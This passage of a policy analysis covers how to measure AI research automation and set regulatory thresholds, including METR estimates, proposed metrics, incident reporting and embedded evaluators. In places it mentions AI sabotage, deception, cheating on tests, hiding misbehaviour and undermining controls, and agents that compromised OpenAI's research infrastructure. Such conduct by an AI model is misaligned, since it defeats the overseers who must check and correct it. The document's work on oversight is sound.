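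Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's original index, where mathematics has more influence on the top scores. He prefers Anthropic's version because programming agents matter more for automating AI research. But programming is easy to score automatically, so the AECI may rise faster than the models' ability to choose good research directions.

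METR gives two possible explanations for the lower ratio of 1.4 it found using all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models less to benchmarks than other companies did, in which case its index may be the better guide to real progress. The published evidence is not enough to determine which is right.

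### How the verdict changes within the range

The table shows what different estimates would imply. The second column assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the increase over the old pace, and compares the result with the pace Anthropic would have reached without AI. The third uses the simplest version of Cotra's model, which leaves out her adjustment for discoveries becoming harder. This version assumes that better methods and training computation each contributed half of earlier progress, and that AI caused the whole increase.

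| Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 | Pace compared with progress without AI | Implied speedup of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.6 times | 7.8 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 2.1 times | 25 times |

On Cotra's reading, the first column determines whether the threshold is met. A pace of 2 meets it and a pace of 1.9 narrowly misses, but METR's confidence interval is more than ten times as wide as that 0.1 difference. If METR's central estimate of about 2 is right, the true pace is about as likely to be above 2 as below it.

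The second column is a stricter test. If hiring and other changes would have raised the pace by about 20% anyway, a total of 2 is only 1.7 times the pace without AI. The total would have to reach almost 2.7 for AI to double the pace by itself. However, Anthropic requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so this test is probably stricter than the company intended.

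Anthropic has observed a doubling under both tests if the value is 3, but under neither if it is 1.3. METR considered both values plausible. Its evidence therefore supports the claim that Anthropic was close to the threshold and may have crossed it, but not Cotra's more definite conclusion. Waiting for a clear result is also hard to defend, because the confidence interval would probably still include two for some time after a real doubling.

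### The decision of November 10

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a second amendment to its prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed the statement that no current model had met the threshold.

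The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect its research to reach double speed before any released model demonstrates that speedup.

Because Anthropic relied on expectations, it did not have to decide whether the current pace was 1.9 or 2.1, but this also made its decision harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine past acceleration in Anthropic's data, whereas a forecast depends on models that do not exist yet or that few people have seen. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

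Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and working out what the decision implied, and that more reports would follow. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, version 3.4 was still the current policy and did not include the change the company had told investors it was considering.

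## Data needed to tie task-based capability to a threshold

Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold partly because of forecasts that outsiders cannot see, and METR's estimate depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. AI companies already have much of the data that would make such a decision easier to check. Government statistics contain some of the rest, but nobody has collected data on several important questions.

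### Which tasks people do and how long they take

To convert a time horizon into an amount of work, an economist needs to know how paid working time divides among tasks of different lengths. O*NET doesn't contain this information. The American Time Use Survey records how people spend every minute of one day, but it puts most of their time at work into a single category, without dividing it by task.

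A statistical agency could get the missing information by contacting workers at random moments in the working week. It would ask what they were doing, how long the whole task would take, and who had to accept the result. A 40-hour task is 40 times as likely to be in progress at a random moment as a one-hour task, so the answers would show the share of working time that goes to tasks of each length, which the productivity formula requires. The agency would also have to define where a task ends, for example when someone else can use the result.

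AI companies can't get this information from their own records, because sources such as the Anthropic Economic Index cover only the work people bring to AI.

A threshold for AI research needs a narrower list of tasks. Epoch AI has published one, modeled on O*NET, that divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. OpenAI used it in September to classify the text its agents produced. But choosing a research direction may take a senior researcher a week and fill only half a page, so shares of text are a poor measure of how much of the research the agents do. Shares of researchers' time would be a better measure.

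### Human times for long tasks

METR has timed people on very few tasks of eight hours or more, and testing a threshold of one month of work (167 hours) would require much longer ones. A regulator could check whether an agent succeeds on more than half of month-long tasks by testing it once on each of 100 unrelated tasks. The estimated success rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which on METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 is an error of up to a factor of 1.6 in the time horizon.

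Four human attempts at each task would take 66,800 hours, about 26 times as long as all the human attempts for METR's first suite. At $100 an hour, they would cost $6.7 million. This is a lot for a nonprofit but not for a government or a leading AI company. A single attempt per task would cost $1.7 million, but people's times vary so much that some of the estimated task lengths would be badly wrong.

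Finding people to do long tasks without AI may be harder than paying them. Many developers in METR's second trial refused to do even short tasks without it, and few would probably agree to a month. This is a good reason for researchers to collect human completion times soon, including for tasks that no agent can yet do. Companies could also look up how long their staff took to finish projects before they had agents. These records would be cheap, but they would only show how long insiders took, and they would include time spent waiting or working on other things.

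### Logs of delegated work

Besides success and intervention, OpenAI's records of delegated work show how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures, from September, use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs may be lower. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that some researchers' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day.

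The records count interventions but not how long each one takes, so a one-line clarification counts the same as three hours spent rescuing a failed experiment. A more useful log would include an estimate, made before the agent starts, of how long the task would take a person. It would also record the cost of running the agent, the minutes people spend instructing it and checking its work, whether they accept the result, and any faults they find later. An employer could then use its own numbers to calculate the saving from delegation.

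Only the companies can collect this information routinely, but an evaluator with enough access could check a random sample. OpenAI has said it and other developers should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It also describes its measurements as preliminary and wants the field to agree on standards.

### Fourteen measures of research automation

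*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for what to collect. It proposes 14 metrics to track how much of AI research is automated, how this affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. It defines oversight as requiring both an understanding of the research process and the ability to control it. It also rates how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

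| Metric | What it would record | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI performance on research tasks, including time horizons | High | Low |
| Human–AI comparisons | Results of people, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
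| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat on tests | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | High | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | Low to moderate | High |
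| Time allocation | How researchers divide their working time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Faults in AI-generated work, and when people found them | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research or hide misbehavior | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and differences in their output | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
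| Compute distribution | Computation used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Permission lists | What AI may do, and with how much human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Time horizons are part of only the first metric. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting them wherever human completion times are available, but warn that while better benchmark results show automation is getting closer, they don't show how far away it is. Most of the other metrics concern what happens once researchers use the models.

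Two of the metrics would supply numbers that people usually have to assume when calculating savings. One of them, time allocation, would show how long people spend checking AI output. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify activity on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for instructing AI, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes.

Oversight retrospectives would help show how many errors review misses. A company would randomly sample AI-generated outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record what review each received and whether anyone found a fault during review, afterward, or only once the output was in use. If reviewers found 200 faulty outputs and ten more were discovered later, the reviewers missed at least 10 of 210, or almost 5%. The true share is higher if some faults are never found.

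Other metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The capital share of research spending should rise if agents take over work from people, but it can also rise without any additional automation. For example, if a company spends $4 billion on computation and $1 billion on everything else, doubling its computing budget to train a larger model raises its capital share from 80% to 89%. Data on how the company uses its computation would show whether the increase went to training or to agents working for its researchers.

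Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while people find more faults in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. They also want companies to compare safety research with capabilities research, since a speedup in capabilities research alone would leave less time to develop safeguards.

OpenAI already publishes several figures of this kind. It says its November analysis covers agent use relative to labor costs, researchers' time and views on AI, the number of experiments, and the company's own version of the ECI. At least some of these metrics therefore seem practical, though other companies may define them differently. Chan and colleagues warn that comparisons could mislead without common protocols.

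A larger weakness is that many of the metrics describe automation that has already happened. They may also miss the most important change. If choosing research directions is the last step people still do, automating it could speed up progress enormously but would hardly change a metric based on the share of steps automated.

### Staff surveys

Surveys are among the cheapest of these measures, but they can easily fail. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that the company's models posed very little risk from automated research. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the survey was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

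METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. It recommended surveying more people, with finer answer options and different framing, and collecting other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which is public.

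Better survey questions would help, but people might still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial. A company could measure this bias by timing a random sample of its staff's reported tasks with and without AI and comparing the results with the survey answers.

### Adoption and employment

To measure AI's effects on the wider economy, researchers need to know which firms use AI, for what tasks, and what happens to their staff. Official surveys mostly cover the first of these. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, but in late 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, so older and newer answers are hard to compare. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, annually surveys firms with at least ten employees and found that 20% used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

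A firm counts as a user in these surveys whether one person there writes advertisements with a chatbot or its agents process every invoice. Adding a few questions about the tasks involved, the hours they used to take and who checks the results would make the answers much more useful.

Other organizations hold the information about jobs. Payroll companies such as ADP know people's occupations and pay but not whether their employers use AI. AI companies know how much each business customer uses their models but not whom it hires. Tax and unemployment insurance records link workers to firms, but in most US states they don't include occupations. A statistical agency could combine these records in a secure facility and let researchers take out only results that don't identify a person or firm.

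In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have already linked a survey of workers in AI-exposed occupations to government employment records. In 2025 they reported no significant effects of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. Their data predate agents that can do day-long tasks, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of today's models, but researchers could repeat the study every year.

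The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, as introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. New York State already asks employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason.

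The question about unfilled positions matters because the companies in Anthropic's customer study had mostly reduced hiring instead of eliminating occupied positions. New York's form would miss nearly all of this effect. But these reports depend on the employer's judgment of the cause. An employer may credit AI for a reduction caused by falling sales, or blame sales for one caused by AI if it fears bad publicity. Agencies would get more reliable data by collecting AI use and employment separately and letting researchers estimate the connection.

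### Incidents

Incident records are the most direct evidence that a capability has become dangerous. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but the number of incidents is hard to interpret without a measure of how much work the agents did. At OpenAI, agents' running time more than tripled relative to human working time between the end of May and mid-August 2026. If incidents had also tripled over that period, the rate per hour of agent work might not have changed.

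For each incident, Chan and colleagues would record the model, the task, how much autonomy the model had, how the company noticed, the possible damage, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. If the records also included how long the task takes a human and the total hours of similar work, they would show whether incidents become more common as agents take on longer tasks. The incident count would still be too low if some models hide what they do.

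Researchers also need data on incidents that occur before a model's release. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model shortly before release will miss problems that arise earlier. It adds that some of the most serious risks come from a company's internal use of a model and from weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

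### Confidentiality, privacy and incentives

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this data. Figures on computation can reveal a company's strategy to competitors, and a list of what agents may do without approval could help an attacker. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. They consider this promising for data on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share.

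Industry totals conceal individual companies' figures less well when few companies report. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. With four or five, the total may still reveal a lot about the largest. Totals also can't show whether one company has met its own threshold. A regulator would need that company's figures to decide, but could publish its conclusion without disclosing them.

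METR has planned a similar arrangement without a regulator. It wants to periodically assess risk at each company, using information it requests from them, and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. This works only if the companies cooperate, and a company with worrying data has the most reason to refuse.

Workers also need protection, because software that classifies everything on a researcher's screen would let a manager see who takes long breaks or struggles with a task. Chan and colleagues recommend publishing only the mean and median for all researchers, but the company would still have the individual records unless an outside organization collected the data and returned only group averages. Chan and colleagues suggest using outside organizations for staff surveys, where people may also answer more honestly if their employer can't see their responses.

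The companies' incentives are harder to deal with. A company may understate automation to avoid government intervention, or overstate it to impress customers and investors. Anthropic's public and private reports in August, for example, gave different impressions of the same estimate. Independent checks would help, and so would setting the definitions before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a company could later redefine an "intervention" and raise its agents' unassisted success rate without changing anything else.

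### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company without being employed by it, are the main attempt so far to check such data without publishing all of it. In September 2026, Anthropic and other developers signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it has begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

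Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

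OpenAI followed on November 16, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its own agreement. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to assess OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be redacted. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined.

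Transluce's agreement with OpenAI forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seriously limits what outsiders can learn for a threshold on AI research, because a company's strongest internal models may speed up its research months before customers can use them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of its foundation's board, will receive the full report. The committee could act on findings about internal models, but outsiders could not check whether its decision was right.

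Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. Under a further restriction quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

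Several safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge.

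For thresholds on AI research, what the assessments cover matters as much as the access assessors get. OpenAI's first four assessments are about alignment and safeguards. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four is meant to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research, although METR measured this at Anthropic. OpenAI could add such a measurement to the fuller assessments it is discussing for 2027.

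Evaluators also need time to publish. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI issued in September give the company time to fix problems before assessors make them public. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but when assessors find that a company has crossed a threshold, the public may need to know before the company has finished responding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

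### What a trigger has to specify

A government rule requiring an investigation when an AI agent reaches a one-month time horizon on research work would be too vague to enforce unless it named the field and the success rate. A model's time horizon differs greatly between fields and is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

The threshold would also have to specify the task suite and whether a month means an insider's or a newcomer's working time. Evaluators should keep most tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, and replace tasks that turn out to have faulty scoring. They would also need to publish how each change affects older models' scores. Otherwise, a change of suite like the one that lengthened GPT-5's horizon could push an unchanged model over the threshold.

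The test conditions also matter, because a developer could keep its model below the threshold by testing it with a poor scaffold or a small token budget. The rule could require the best scaffold the developer uses internally and set the budget as a share of what human labor would cost. It should cover the developer's strongest internal model. A body that the developer neither owns nor pays should run the test or repeat a random part of it.

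The rule also has to specify how to treat uncertain results. With a 40-hour threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 would be well below the threshold by METR's central estimate of 12 hours but above it by the upper end of the interval, 66 hours. A rule that uses the upper end covers dangerous models earlier and gives developers a reason to support better measurement, since a narrower interval would delay the trigger.

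How often developers need to test depends on how fast horizons grow. *METR Time Horizons* gives a growth rate of about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. If developers test every six months, a model's horizon could be more than three times the threshold before anyone notices. Testing every two months would keep the increase between tests to about 50%. Horizons can also jump suddenly with a new model, so developers should test during training as well as on a schedule.

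Finally, the rule has to define what the consequences apply to. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. The following week, the computation used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline. A restriction on one model can therefore leave total research almost unchanged. This is acceptable if the danger comes from that model, but not if the purpose is to slow research in general.

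### How much warning a threshold gives

At the recent rate, the time horizon of leading models would grow from 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) to one month (167 hours) in 7.4 months, or around the start of July 2027.

Measurement errors shift this date. If the true horizon in November was 20 or 80 hours instead of 40, the date moves 3.6 months later or earlier, respectively. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is much wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth, so a rule based on the upper end could take effect more than a year before one based on the lower end.

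Testing and investigation take up much of the available warning time. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a horizon, and its assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks. METR published its review of the risks from Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later, which is long enough for horizons to double.

Legislation takes even longer, so a threshold that was sensible when a legislature passed it could be far too low by the time it applies. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect about a year after the governor signed it, and at the recent rate, horizons grow about tenfold in that time. California's yearly review of its definitions would leave a similar gap. A legislature could avoid this by writing the measurement method into law and letting a regulator update the number every few months.

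A regulator can also set the threshold lower to allow for errors and delays. The table shows the effect for a regulator that wants to act before models reach a true horizon of 167 hours. It assumes that horizons double every 3.6 months and that measurement errors are normally distributed on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling, which is close to the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. It also assumes that the error stays the same from one test to the next, as it would if the suite's tasks were consistently too easy or too hard.

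| Measured horizon that triggers the rule | Average warning | Chance that the alarm comes too late | Chance of less than four months' warning | Chance of more than a year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | None | 50% | 87% | Under 1% |
| 84 hours | 3.6 months | 16% | 54% | 1% |
| 42 hours | 7.2 months | 2% | 19% | 9% |
| 21 hours | 10.8 months | Under 1% | 3% | 37% |

If an investigation takes four months, as Apollo Research's work at OpenAI did, a threshold of 84 hours would usually leave too little time to finish it before models reach 167 hours, even though the alarm would rarely come after that point. A threshold of 42 hours would leave enough time in about four cases out of five, but leading models are already very close to it.

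How low to set the threshold depends on how much harm a late alarm does compared with an early one. Suppose each month of delay after models reach 167 hours does nine times as much harm as a month of unnecessary precautions. Expected harm is then lowest when the alarm has a one in ten chance of coming late, because 1/(1 + 9) is 10%. A threshold of about 69 hours gives that chance. Allowing four months for an investigation lowers the threshold to about 32 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed.

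The ratio of nine to one might suit a rule that only requires closer testing, since an unnecessary investigation takes a few months of evaluators' time. A rule that stops a company's research does far more harm when it is wrong. If a month of unnecessary stopping did as much harm as a month of delay, the best threshold would be the full 167 hours, before allowing any time to prepare. The rule would then take effect too late half the time. A regulator could use both rules, investigating at the lower threshold to collect direct evidence of danger before it has to decide whether to stop the research.
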